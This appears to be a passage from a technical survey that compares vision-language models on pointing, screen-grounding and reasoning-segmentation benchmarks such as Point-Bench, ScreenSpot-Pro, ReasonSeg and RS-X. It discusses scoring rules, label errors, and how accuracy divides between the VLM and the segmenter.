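| Model | RefCOCOg test | COCO | Dense200 (crowded) | VisDrone (tiny objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingPI | 90.1 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.9 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 65.6 |
| Rex-Omni | 85.3 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 52.0 |
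| LocateAnything | 76.7 | 73.8 | 78.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.9 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 72.4 | 72.1 | 66.3 | 59.0 |

Astra is close to the specialized model on COCO and VisDrone and ahead of it in crowded scenes. These figures come from the specialized model's own developers, and reruns of other teams' models can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues, who built LocateAnything, report that it scores 91.0 on the RefCOCOg test set, 83.9 on COCO and 87.6 on Dense200, which is 10 to 14 points higher than in this table. Qwen3.5-9B scores 65.4 on Dense200 in *GroundingPI* but 10.5 in *WeVisOne-VL*, a gap so large that it must come mainly from the prompt, the parser or the reasoning setting.

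Astra also scores 85.9 on RefSpatial, compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's published score of 35.6. RefSpatial tests spatial instructions for robots, including locating objects and choosing where to place them. The gap suggests that the newest models are much better at pointing in relation to other things, but RefSpatial doesn't require a model to interpret a mark on the image, as the steerable queries do.

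### Whether the scores predict anything else

*PointArena* also reports a public comparison in which people gave an instruction to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The ratings from more than 4,500 votes agreed well with Point-Bench scores, which accounted for 85% of the variation in ratings across the five models in both tests (R² = 0.85).

In a third test, a robot arm picked up or placed objects wherever Molmo-7B-D, GPT-4o or a person pointed. The paper reports an even stronger relation between the robot's results and Point-Bench scores, but a linear fit to three data points is weak evidence. The votes are better evidence for using Point-Bench as a general measure, although they also cover few models.

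### Whether written reasoning helps

*PointArena* found that models pointed less accurately when asked to reason in writing first. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy fell from 46.8% to 30.9%, a drop too large to be chance. It got worse in all five categories, including the one meant to require reasoning, where it fell from 43.2% to 24.9%. GPT-4o's average fell from 29.5% to 26.6%, which could be chance.

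The reasoning may be only part of the cause. Adding two worked examples to the prompt also lowered Gemini's score, to 39.7%, so some of the loss may come from changing the prompt that suits it best. The scoring program could also lower scores if it reads the whole reply, because it would then mark a model on a tentative point that the model goes on to correct.

The result applies to instructions given to two models from 2024 and 2025, and shouldn't be extended to models trained to reason. Such training helped with similar-looking objects in the Ref-Adv results above. *WeVisOne-VL* used Qwen3.5's reasoning mode because it did better in the paper's evaluation, which covered many tasks besides pointing.

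### Training on regions instead of single points

Pointing data usually gives one coordinate pair as the answer, even though any point on the object would be correct. Training a model to reproduce that pair penalises it for a point two centimetres away on the same car. *PointRL* avoids this by turning existing boxes and masks into target regions. Reinforcement learning uses these regions only to score the model's answers, and the model never receives them as input.

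A point anywhere inside the region gets full credit for location. A point outside it, at a distance of *d* pixels, gets

$$s = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ is 40 pixels for most queries. A point 80 pixels away scores 0.14. One 20 pixels away would score 0.88, but the method caps outside points at 0.70 or less so that a near miss never earns as much as a hit. The cap is lower for boxes than for masks, since a box is a less reliable guide to where the object is.

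For queries with several targets, the program pairs each point with at most one target and adds a term for the count. With *m* targets, *a* extra points and *b* missing ones, this term is

$$S_{\text{count}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1.2\,a + 3.0\,b}{m}\right)$$

For ten cars, one extra point lowers this reward term from 1 to 0.89, and one missing point lowers it to 0.74. Another term penalizes points within 5 pixels of each other. If a query includes a marked point and the model's answer merely stays near it, the main reward can't exceed 0.25.

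Training on only 1,647 examples raised Qwen3.5-4B's Point-Bench score from 56.1% to 65.6%. It gained 13 percentage points on counting, 12 on reasoning and 10.5 on steerable queries, but only 2 on spatial ones. The 2-billion-parameter version rose from 25.3% to 56.8%, slightly above the 4-billion-parameter model's score before this training. The training probably taught the models to use what they could already recognize and to answer in the expected form, since so few examples are unlikely to teach a model to recognize many new things.

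The experiment doesn't show which part of the reward matters most. A version rewarded only for location reached 60.2% overall and had most of the gain on counting. But every version kept fixed penalties for repeated points and badly wrong counts, so even this one learned something about how many points to give. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### PixMo-Points

PixMo-Points, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests how well models point at objects in a wide range of photographs. MolmoPoint-8B has an F1 score of 89.2, compared with 85.2 for the older Molmo2-8B. The improvement comes mainly from finding more of the objects, which raised recall from 85.5 to 90.4. MolmoPoint-8B also places fewer stray points, and precision rose from 86.4 to 89.3.

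In the same comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scores 77.8, Qwen3-VL-8B 53.4 and GPT-5.2 31.6. Ai2 built the test and also trained the Molmo models on nearly half a million pointing examples, so the test probably favors them. The comparison between the two Molmo models is fairer because their training data is almost the same.

Scores from other papers can't be compared directly with these. *WeVisOne-VL* reports 72.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B, almost 19 points more than Clark and colleagues measured for the same model. The 4-billion-parameter model introduced in *WeVisOne-VL* has the highest score in that paper's table, 74.7, but we can't tell from this whether it is better or worse than Gemini 3 Pro.

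### Why screens are a stricter test

A program that operates a computer from screenshots has to click the right place to follow an instruction. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this with 1,581 queries about 23 professional applications on three operating systems. Zhang and colleagues explain that it focuses on high-resolution screens. According to Clark and colleagues, OSWorld-G also tests whether models can find particular interface elements in high-resolution screenshots of real software. ScreenSpot-V2, an older and easier set, covers phone, desktop and web screens.

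The average ScreenSpot-Pro target covers 0.07% of the screen, which is the area of a square 76 pixels wide on a screen 3,840 pixels wide. A click aimed at the centre of that square misses if it lands more than 38 pixels to the left or right, or 1% of the screen's width. For the smallest RefCOCO target, that margin is about 8% of the image's width if the target is square.

A miss on a screen can also trigger the wrong action. A click that misses a toolbar button may land on the next button and activate it, whereas a point that misses a large dog in a photograph often lands on grass. Zhang and colleagues note that some computer operations, such as closing a file without saving it, can't be undone.

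### Current scores on screens

| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9 | 93.2 | 86.7 | *GroundingPI* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 72.7 | 35.5 | Clark and colleagues |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 95.9 | 68.4 | 69.7 | Clark and colleagues |
| GroundingPI | 96.2 | 65.8 | 74.8 | *GroundingPI* |
| MolmoPoint-GUI-8B | 93.4 | 60.2 | 70.0 | Clark and colleagues |
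| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.5 | 58.8 | 63.5 | *GroundingPI* |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 81.1 | 55.1 | 49.3 | *GroundingPI* |
| Claude 3.7 | 87.6 | 27.7 | Not reported | Clark and colleagues |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on all three screen tests, and it leads by more than 20 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. In July 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that models working without outside help were still below 65% on that benchmark. *GroundingPI* tested Astra at high reasoning effort, and its researchers had no reason to overstate the score of a competitor that beat their own model by 27 points. On photographs, their model leads Astra on six of the seven pointing sets, so accuracy on one kind of image is a poor guide to accuracy on the other.

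Most models in the table score above 90 on ScreenSpot-V2 but about 25 to 35 points lower on ScreenSpot-Pro, so they can handle ordinary interfaces but have more trouble with small targets and specialized software. Gemini 3 Pro's 35.5 on OSWorld-G looks suspicious because it is 37 points below the model's ScreenSpot-Pro score, while no other model in the comparison by Clark and colleagues drops by more than 6 points between those two benchmarks. A problem with the prompt or the coordinate convention seems more likely than a real gap in ability.

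Some of the errors come from not knowing which element to click. Phi-Ground, a model trained by Zhang and colleagues, scores 43.2 on ScreenSpot-Pro when given the original instruction. When a larger model first wrote a detailed description of the target, the score rose to 55.0, which eliminated about a fifth of the errors. A longer description can also include hints about where to look, so the improvement doesn't come only from understanding the software.

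### What zooming in can change

Zooming in gives a model more pixels for each target. If a system shrinks a 3,840-pixel-wide screenshot to 1,568 pixels, a 76-pixel-wide button becomes 31 pixels wide. If it first crops out a region a quarter of the screen's width and height, the button keeps all 76 pixels and fills about 1.1% of the image instead of 0.07%. But if the crop misses the target, the model can't locate it correctly.

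The closest controlled evidence on zooming is the test mentioned earlier, in which Clark and colleagues raised the number of image crops to 64. It tests the same benefit, extra detail, but without zooming in on one region. The general MolmoPoint-8B improved from 36.4 to 39.4 on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 54.9 to 56.5 on OSWorld-G. The screen version gained less than a point on ScreenSpot-Pro, or about 14 more targets, and stayed at 70.0 on OSWorld-G. It had already been trained with 48 crops, so 64 added only modest detail.

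Greater detail can also reduce accuracy, as it did in that test for the models that write coordinates as text. Cropping in several steps avoids this problem by keeping each input at a size the model was trained on, but it requires more computation. A perfect zoom could add at most 7 points to Astra's score on ScreenSpot-Pro. Smaller models could gain much more, provided they can identify which element to look for.

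### Double pointing and too many points

Because a point doesn't mark where an object ends, a model can easily mark the same object twice. In one example from *WeVisOne-VL*, Rex-Omni puts extra points on some heart-shaped balloons in a bunch. The effect on the score depends on the rule. Suppose that a photograph contains ten blue cars:

| Answer | Point-Bench | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One point on each car | Pass | 1.00 |
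| One point on each car and a second on one of them | Fail | 0.95 |
| Ten points, with two on one car and none on another | Fail | 0.90 |
| Three points on each car | Fail | 0.50 |

The F1 column uses the same standard rule as *PinGround*, in which each object can match only one point and all other points count as false positives. The third answer shows why a correct count is not enough, since it has the right number of points but none on one of the cars.

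Clark and colleagues reduce double pointing, where the model marks the same object twice, by making the model go through the image in a fixed order and blocking a second point in the same 14-pixel square. They found that two points in one square were almost always on the same object. The block doesn't prevent two points at opposite ends of a car.

A model can also keep adding points after it has run out of objects. MolmoPoint has a "no more points" choice to prevent this. In a smaller training experiment, removing that choice raised the share of video-counting answers with more than ten points and at least twice the correct number from 3.6% to 10.3%. The effect on photographs was small, with F1 on PixMo-Points falling from 85.2 to 84.7.

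The fixed order may lower the model's score on Point-Bench. When the researchers removed it, the Point-Bench score rose from 67.8 to 71.2, while F1 on PixMo-Points fell from 85.2 to 83.6. They suggest that a model free to choose its order begins with the easiest point. Outside the counting category, Point-Bench scores only the first point, on the assumption that the model is most confident about it. In a fixed order, the first point is the earliest in the image sequence. Removing the fixed order could therefore raise the Point-Bench score without making the model better at finding objects, at least on queries where it returns more than one point.

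### Whole object or part

A point on the handle of a mug in a shop window could refer to the handle, the mug or the whole shelf display. If the query is "the mug", the point counts as correct whether the model located the entire mug or only its handle. A box or mask would distinguish the two cases.

Queries about parts are a better test, because pointing at the rest of the object then counts as a miss. In another example from *WeVisOne-VL*, the query is for a curved hook, but Rex-Omni and LocateAnything both point to the attached handle, which is the wrong part of the right object. MolmoPoint-8B scores 85.9% on affordance queries, which shows that a current model can usually choose the right part when the query requires it.

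*PinGround* reports that using the centre of a box as the point works for compact objects but often fails for chairs and dining tables, because the centre may fall on the background or on something else. Converting a point to an outline requires a program to guess how much of the object the point stands for. A segmenter given a point on a sleeve can return the sleeve, the shirt or the person, and each would be a reasonable mask.

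## Mask accuracy and reasoning segmentation

A mask shows whether an answer refers to the sleeve, the shirt or the whole person, but in most systems producing the mask takes another component as well as the VLM.

### Who draws the outline

LISA introduced reasoning segmentation, the task of outlining an object that a query only implies. Its language model writes a special token instead of coordinates, and a trained layer converts the vector behind that token into a form that SAM's mask decoder can use to draw the outline. Nobody can read the vector, so when a mask covers the wrong object, it's unclear from the mask whether the error came from the language model or the decoder. *SeGDeP* (2026) links Qwen3-VL-4B to SAM 3 in a similar way. Training starts with a connector between the two models, then expands to include SAM 3's mask decoder and a small set of weights added to the VLM.

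In Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner, the VLM writes coordinates instead. Yan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit to Segment*, set out the steps for their own system, SWiM, which has the same design. The VLM reads the image and the query, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a box *b* and a point *p* for each target. A program passes the image *I* and these coordinates to SAM 2, a later version of SAM, and merges the *n* masks that SAM 2 returns:

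$$M = \bigcup_{j=1}^{n} S(I, b_j, p_j)$$

SAM 2, written *S* in the formula, never receives the query. It outlines whatever best fits the VLM's box and point, so the VLM determines which object is segmented. The CoT Referring method gives the segmenter more input, with a box and 25 points, each labeled yes or no.

SAM 3 Agent pairs a VLM with SAM 3, a segmenter that takes a short noun phrase, such as "bicycle", and outlines every match in the image. *LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) describes how the agent handles a longer query. The VLM reduces the query to a simple phrase and sends it to SAM 3, which returns its masks as a numbered overlay on the image. The VLM inspects the masks and selects those that answer the query, tries another phrase, or reports that nothing matches. In an example from *SAM 3* (2025), the agent tries phrases including "Mario" and "pixel character" before selecting mask 2. Because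 SAM 3 draws all the outlines, the VLM can reject a poor mask but can't correct its edges.

A VLM can also write the mask itself, as Text4Seg and Text4Seg++ do with text that describes the image region by region. Text4Seg divides the image into a grid and labels the cells row by row. Run-length codes shorten the description by recording how often a label repeats. Suppose a 16 by 16 grid covers the 640 by 480 photograph from the earlier examples, so each cell measures 40 by 30 pixels. The target spans (400, 300) to (600, 400), and a row that crosses it becomes "10 background, 5 target, 1 background", three entries instead of 16. The grid also limits how closely the mask can fit. The target is 100 pixels high, so a mask three cells high has an IoU of 0.90 with it, and a mask four cells high has an IoU of 0.83.

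Text4Seg requires fine-tuning, but LLMSeg (unrelated to the 2024 LLM-Seg) uses an unmodified VLM. The VLM writes the control points of a curve, and ordinary code fills in the curve. A later section describes LLMSeg in detail because it shows what VLMs can do without a segmenter.

*SPiXSeg* (2026) segments images by classifying superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. The model predicts which groups belong to the target, so the mask's edge can only run along the borders between groups.

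| System | What the VLM provides | What draws the outline |
|---|---|---|
| LISA, SeGDeP | A vector | A trained mask decoder |
| Seg-Zero, VisionReasoner, SWiM | Boxes and points | A promptable segmenter such as SAM 2 |
| SAM 3 Agent | A noun phrase, then a choice of masks | SAM 3 |
| SPiXSeg | A class for each superpixel | The grouping of pixels |
| Text4Seg, LLMSeg | Grid labels or curves, as text | The VLM |

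### The questions in ReasonSeg

ReasonSeg, the usual test for these systems, comes from the same paper as LISA. Each item has an image, a written query and a mask of the target. The query typically describes the target by its purpose or role. One query is an explanation of how to brew tea, followed by a question about which container someone would probably use next to pour the hot water. Another is a request for an object that could help children learn letters and words. A few are as direct as "the spare wheel".

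ReasonSeg has 200 validation items and 779 test items. Some developers use its separate training set, while others leave it out. Hamdi found that queries average 18 words in the validation set and 21 in the test set. Hamdi also measured the masks and found that the target consists of at least two separate pieces in 63 validation items and that about 7% of the targets have holes. Four validation items and two test items have an empty mask because the object is absent, so ReasonSeg provides almost no evidence of whether a system can refuse.

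### Scores on the original benchmark

The table gives gIoU, the mask IoU averaged over all items. A dash marks a score missing from the comparisons by Hamdi, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *StAR*, and by Yan and colleagues. StAR is another system that passes boxes and points to SAM 2.

| System | VLM | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3, given the query alone | None | 13.1 | 8.4 |
| LISA, not trained on ReasonSeg | LLaVA 7B | 44.4 | 36.8 |
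| LISA, trained on ReasonSeg | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 65.0 | 61.3 |
| Seg-Zero | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6 | 57.5 |
| VisionReasoner | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 63.6 |
| LLMSeg | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.6 | 68.3 |
| SWiM | Qwen3-VL-32B | – | 71.5 |
| StAR | Qwen3-VL-32B | – | 72.1 |
| SAM 3 Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 | 74.0 |

The validation set has only 200 items. Hamdi resampled them and got a 95% margin of error of roughly ±3.5 points for a score near 70. By the same reasoning, the margin on the test set is a little under 2 points.

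Seg-Zero scores about 20 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter LISA, but its design accounts for only part of the difference. Without training on ReasonSeg, LISA with LLaVA-1.5 7B, a newer version of the same VLM, scores 53.6 and 48.8, which closes about half the gap. Training on ReasonSeg adds another 7 or 8 points.

Later systems haven't clearly passed SAM 3 Agent on the test set. StAR reaches 72.7 when it generates 32 answers per query and keeps the masks that most of them support. SWiM reaches 72.4 when it takes its earlier attempts as input and also uses a vote. Both scores are within the margin of the agent's 74.0, and both systems use a VLM that is probably much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SPiXSeg* claims the best validation score in its comparison and the second best test score, behind a system called UFO. Its developers trained it on ReasonSeg's training set, which the agent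 never used.

Scoring by cIoU, which pools pixels across all images, can reverse this order. On the validation set, LLMSeg has a cIoU of 71.5, above the 66.0 of SAM 3 Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Hamdi presents this as the best result for any system without task-specific training. On the test set, the agent leads by 72.1 to 65.8, and it leads on gIoU in both sets. The validation set has only 200 images, so a few large objects can decide cIoU. Three identical runs of one LLMSeg variant had a standard deviation of 4.6 points in cIoU and 0.9 in gIoU.

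### Revised labels and harder questions

Faulty labels account for some of the points models lose on ReasonSeg scores. Yun and colleagues found masks that didn't match their query, masks with poor edges and queries that could also refer to areas outside the mask. They corrected 113 masks, reworded three queries and removed 13 items, then merged the validation and test sets into one benchmark, ReasonSeg-R (RS-R). The changes affect up to 13% of the original 979 items.

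Correcting the labels raises most scores slightly. VisionReasoner scores 63.6 on the original test set and 64.8 on the corrected set, RS-R, while StAR with Qwen3-VL-8B goes from 70.6 to 73.8. RS-R also includes the validation images, so not all of the change comes from better labels. Faulty labels account for only a few of the 26 points between the best test score and 100.

The same researchers built ReasonSeg-X (RS-X) to test harder reasoning. They chose images with plenty of context from OpenImages, a large public photograph collection, and sorted the queries into four types:

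- finding an object for a purpose
- using general or specialist knowledge
- comparing objects or following their relations
- combining several steps or conditions

People wrote most of the queries because GPT-5's initial drafts were too easy or didn't fit the intended type. Annotators made each mask by giving SAM 2 a box or a point, and checked one another's work. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 then looked for remaining errors. The benchmark has 240 items for training, 156 for validation and 773 for testing, including some whose target is absent.

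The next table shows gIoU on the ReasonSeg test set, RS-R and the RS-X test set, with RS-X also broken down by type. The StAR and SWiM versions shown were not trained on RS-X.

| System and VLM | ReasonSeg | RS-R | RS-X | Purpose | Knowledge | Comparison | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 Agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6 | 63.1 | 34.4 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 35.3 | 17.9 |
| SAM 3 Agent, Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.2 | 69.3 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 40.5 | 25.8 |
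| SAM 3 Agent, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.8 | 72.4 | 49.8 | 57.8 | 55.5 | 49.6 | 30.8 |
| VisionReasoner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.6 | 64.8 | 42.2 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 39.4 | 24.5 |
| StAR, Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.6 | 71.3 | 54.0 | 60.9 | 62.5 | 53.5 | 33.5 |
| SWiM, Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.5 | 73.6 | 62.6 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 58.5 | 52.4 |

SAM 3 Agent with Qwen3-VL-8B scores 70.2 on ReasonSeg but only 42.3 on RS-X. Yan and colleagues published this comparison in September 2026, but both figures already appear in the March paper by Yun and colleagues. In their supplement, Yun and colleagues report that agents with Qwen3-VL failed to return a mask far more often than those with Qwen2.5-VL. They say they therefore excluded the Qwen3-VL agents from their own comparison, although their main table includes this one. The 70.2 is also identical to the score that SAM 3's developers had published. Part of the 28-point drop could therefore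 come from broken tool calls, or from comparing the developers' run with a new one.

The decline is clear. The agent loses 28 and 22 points with the two Qwen2.5-VL models, and VisionReasoner loses 21. SWiM with the 32-billion-parameter VLM loses only 9.

These losses come mostly from choosing the wrong target. Within each row, the segmenter is the same for all four types of query, yet StAR scores 62.5 on knowledge queries and 33.5 on multi-step queries. Smaller or more intricate targets could lower the multi-step score somewhat, but they are unlikely to halve it. The size of the VLM also matters more on multi-step queries. After training on RS-X, StAR scores 73.8 on RS-R with either the 8- or the 32-billion-parameter VLM, but on the multi-step queries in RS-X it scores 47.2 with the larger VLM and 37.0 with the smaller one.

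Yan and colleagues give examples of such errors. In one, the query is for a convenient means of transport that also provides exercise. Most of SWiM's eight sampled answers marked a scooter in the foreground, so a vote among them chose the scooter too. Given those eight answers as extra input, the model marked a bicycle on its second attempt. In another example, the query is for the part of a person that indicates their role in a festival. Most samples included a large headdress, which looks like a defensible answer, but the label covers the face. The vote scored an IoU of 11.5% and the second attempt 92.6%.

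Naming the target before locating it also helps. Yun and colleagues trained StAR to write a short label, such as "the owner of the largest dog", before the coordinates. When they reversed the order at test time, the 7-billion-parameter version's score on RS-X fell from 49.2 to 46.3. Some of that loss may come from using an order the model wasn't trained on. The segmenter doesn't receive the label, so a better outline can't explain the difference.

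RS-X may favour systems that use SAM 2, because its annotators drew the masks with SAM 2. StAR and SWiM both use it, so when they are given a correct box, their masks will often match the annotator's edges almost exactly. SAM 3 may lose points for drawing a slightly different edge that is just as good. This could account for a few points of StAR's 12-point lead over the agent with Qwen3-VL-8B, but probably not most of it.

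### Covering a region and separating its objects

ReasonSeg merges all the pieces of an answer into one mask before scoring it. If the query is for the cups on a table and two of them touch, a system can outline both as one region without lowering its score. InstructSAM found that separating instances is harder than covering the region they occupy, so a high gIoU on ReasonSeg doesn't show that a system could count the cups or give a robot the mask of a single cup.

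LLMSeg suggests why boxes help. On the 63 targets with several pieces, the cIoU of the first outline fell from 63.9 to 52.6 when Hamdi had the VLM trace outlines over the whole image without first drawing a box around each object. Later corrections closed the gap across the whole validation set. The test scores the merged mask, so it shows that boxes help the model cover all the pieces, but not whether the model keeps them separate.

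### Outlines without a segmenter

LLMSeg tests whether a VLM can draw a usable mask with no segmenter and no extra training. It works in three stages. First, the VLM draws a box around each object that matches the query and briefly describes its shape. It then traces each object by writing control points for a closed curve. With control points *p*, each position *u* along the curve is

$$C(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} B_{i,d}(u)\,p_i$$

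Each weight *B* is zero except near its own control point, so one misplaced point distorts only part of the outline. The VLM sets the curve's degree *d* to 1 for straight edges or 3 for smooth ones. A program then fills in the area inside the curve and cuts off anything outside the box.

In the third stage, the VLM views its mask laid over the image, marks small areas where the mask should grow or shrink, and traces new curves inside them. This repeats until three passes in a row change less than 0.5% of the boxed area, or for at most eight passes. For "the spare wheel", the VLM's first outline used 24 control points and reached an IoU of 84.1%. It included a piece of the car's fender that covers part of the wheel. Removing that piece and trimming the edge raised the IoU to 91.9%.

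Hamdi ran the same procedure with 21 VLMs on the ReasonSeg validation set, with a limit of 12 passes. The table shows nine of the VLMs.

| VLM | gIoU, first outline | gIoU, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.6 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49.0 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 |
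| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 13.4 | 14.2 |

GPT-6 Astra's first outline scores slightly higher than the 72.4 that Hamdi measured for SAM 3 Agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The agent's published score with Gemini 2.5 Pro is higher than both, at 77.0. Still, a general-purpose model can now draw masks from scratch about as well as some systems that include a dedicated segmenter. GPT-5.4, released six months earlier, scored less than half as high as Astra.

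The lowest scores are poor evidence of those models' visual ability. Qwen3-VL-235B gave no usable reply for 49% of the items, which count as zero. On the items it did answer, it averages about 49, the same as Claude Opus 5. GLM-4.6V scored 13.4, although its boxes find 88.5% of RefCOCO targets in tests by Zhu and colleagues. If it had boxed just half of the ReasonSeg targets properly, filling in those boxes would probably have scored well above 13.4. A misread coordinate scale is a plausible cause, since LLMSeg works in pixels and *FindIt* treats the coordinates of a smaller GLM-4.6V model as normalized. Hamdi didn't diagnose the weak results.

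Having a VLM correct its outline over several passes helps only when it can spot its own mistakes. Corrections lowered the score for 11 of the 21 models, and the largest drop was 8.3 points, for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 3.7 points, mostly in the first four passes. The form of the outline matters less. Gemini's final gIoU changed by less than a point when it wrote polygons instead of choosing between straight and smooth curves.

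On other datasets, LLMSeg usually finds the object but draws a loose edge. Hamdi compared it with SAM 3 on COCO and LVIS, where the query is a category name. The comparison used average precision, a detection score that rewards correct objects and penalizes false ones. On LVIS, boxes drawn around the two systems' masks score almost the same at an IoU threshold of 0.5, at 79.3 for LLMSeg and 79.6 for SAM 3. At a threshold of 0.9, LLMSeg's masks score 16.4 and SAM 3's score 42.5. On COCO, the mask scores at 0.9 are 16.4 for LLMSeg and 24.3 for SAM 3. These comparisons cover only 48 LVIS images and 62 COCO images, but the pattern is clear at both thresholds. LLMSeg's few dozen control points can't follow every bend in an outline, and it does worst on thin or deeply indented shapes, such as the blood vessels in a retina or the gaps between fingers.

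LLMSeg does better than SAM 3 on unusual images. Its average box precision is 31.4, compared with 14.2 for SAM 3, on RF-100VL, a collection of 100 small datasets that includes medical scans, aerial photographs and industrial inspection images. Hamdi doesn't report a score for SAM 3 Agent on this collection, but the agent can only select from masks that SAM 3 proposes, so it would probably have trouble with the same images.

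For everyday photographs, a dedicated segmenter is cheaper and much faster. SAM 3 Agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash takes a median of 11 seconds per image, while LLMSeg takes 153 seconds with the same VLM. LLMSeg also costs nearly twice as much, by an estimate that excludes reasoning text.

### Dividing the credit

In a run by Hamdi, SAM 3 scores 13.1 on the validation set when it receives only the query. It scores 77.0 when Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses the phrases and the masks. SAM 3 is designed to take a noun phrase, and the queries average 18 words, so the 13.1 reflects its inability to interpret them and is weak evidence of how accurately it draws masks. The two scores therefore don't justify crediting 64 points to the VLM and 13 to the segmenter.

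How much the VLM adds depends on how hard the query is to interpret:

| Query | SAM 3 alone | SAM 3 Agent | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question (ReasonSeg validation) | 13.1 | 72.4 | gIoU |
| Short description of one object (RefCOCO validation) | 38.7 | 75.3 | gIoU |
| Category name (LVIS) | 50.1 | 51.0 | F1 for finding every instance, adjusted for absent objects |
| Category name (COCO) | 52.4 | 49.9 | Same as LVIS |

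Hamdi ran all of these tests, using Gemini 3.7 Flash in the first two rows and Gemma 4 31B in the last two. The LVIS and COCO scores use a different scoring rule, so scores can be compared only within a row. The VLM adds 59 points when the query is a question and 37 when it is a short description. It adds almost nothing when the query is a category name, and on COCO the agent does slightly worse than SAM 3 alone.

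Keeping SAM 3 and changing the VLM shows how much the choice of VLM matters. In the scores published by SAM 3's developers, which Hamdi reproduces, the agent's validation gIoU ranges from 62.2 to 77.0:

| VLM in SAM 3 Agent | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 76.6 | 73.7 |
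| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 | 74.0 |

In the first two Qwen2.5-VL rows, as in the RS-X results, the larger VLM leads by a wide margin. But the top three VLMs are less than 4 points apart on both sets. Once a VLM usually picks the right object, most of the remaining error comes from SAM 3's mask edges, the labels and a minority of difficult queries, so a better VLM improves the score less.

The opposite test keeps the VLM and changes who draws. This table again uses the validation set, and the last column shows LLMSeg's result after corrections:

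| VLM | SAM 3 draws | The VLM draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.1 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.5 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.4 | 69.4 |

The three models score almost the same with SAM 3 but differ by up to 13 points without it. SAM 3 adds 17 points for Gemma 4 31B and only 3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the segmenter's contribution depends on the model. It contributes most when the VLM can identify the right object but can't trace it. Some of the gain may also come from better object selection, because SAM 3 shows the VLM a set of candidate objects.

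Training the VLM can matter as much as the segmenter. Four systems built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B have test scores of 57.5 (Seg-Zero), 63.0 (SAM 3 Agent), 63.6 (VisionReasoner) and 67.5 (StAR). SAM 3 Agent has the newest segmenter but uses the VLM without extra training, and it scores lower than StAR, which uses the older SAM 2.

### What the score says about the VLM

When a VLM passes a box or a phrase to a fixed segmenter, the mask score mainly measures whether the VLM chose the right object. Suppose it chooses correctly for a share *a* of the queries, the segmenter's masks for those have an average IoU of *q*, and the masks on wrong objects score zero. Then

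$$\text{gIoU} = a \times q$$

A gIoU of 0.77 could come from a VLM that is right 86% of the time with masks that average 0.90 IoU, or from one that is right 96% of the time with masks that average 0.80. Because average mask IoU can't exceed 1, the VLM must have been right at least 77% of the time under these assumptions.

The same score is a weak measure of how precisely the VLM places edges, because SAM 2 can turn a loose box into a clean outline that hides the boundary error. That may be why gIoU rose by only 1.7 points on RS-X and 0.5 on RS-R when Yun and colleagues added a reward based on the final mask and doubled the number of sampled answers in training.

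LISA's design makes the division even harder, because its developers train the language model and the mask decoder to work together. A specialized system can also be excellent at one kind of query and mediocre at another. X-SAM, trained on both referring expressions and ReasonSeg, has a cIoU of 85.1 on RefCOCO's validation set, almost 10 points above SAM 3 Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its gIoU on ReasonSeg's validation set is 56.6, about 20 points below the agent's. Its RefCOCO masks show that it can outline an object from a short description, but not that its language model can work out which object a question implies.

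Only masks written as text, such as LLMSeg's, test how accurately the VLM itself outlines objects, and even there a program smooths the result and removes specks. For the other designs, two more measurements would separate the VLM's contribution from the segmenter's. One is the accuracy of the box or point that the VLM passes to the segmenter. The other is the segmenter's score when it receives the human-labelled box instead, which directly estimates *q*.

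## The same targets answered in different formats

A test of whether a VLM is more reliable with points, boxes or masks has to use the same model and targets and change only the format. Few published comparisons come close to this. Their percentages should also be compared with care, because some scoring rules are much more lenient than others.

### What a random answer scores

If an object covers 10% of an image, a random point hits it one time in ten. For a square object of that size in the middle of a square image, a box with two opposite corners chosen at random reaches an IoU of 0.5 about once in 110 attempts.

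| Answer | Score | Target covers 10% | Target covers 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | Point hits | 10% | 1% |
| Random box | Accuracy at IoU 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| Box or mask over the whole image | Mean IoU | 0.10 | 0.01 |

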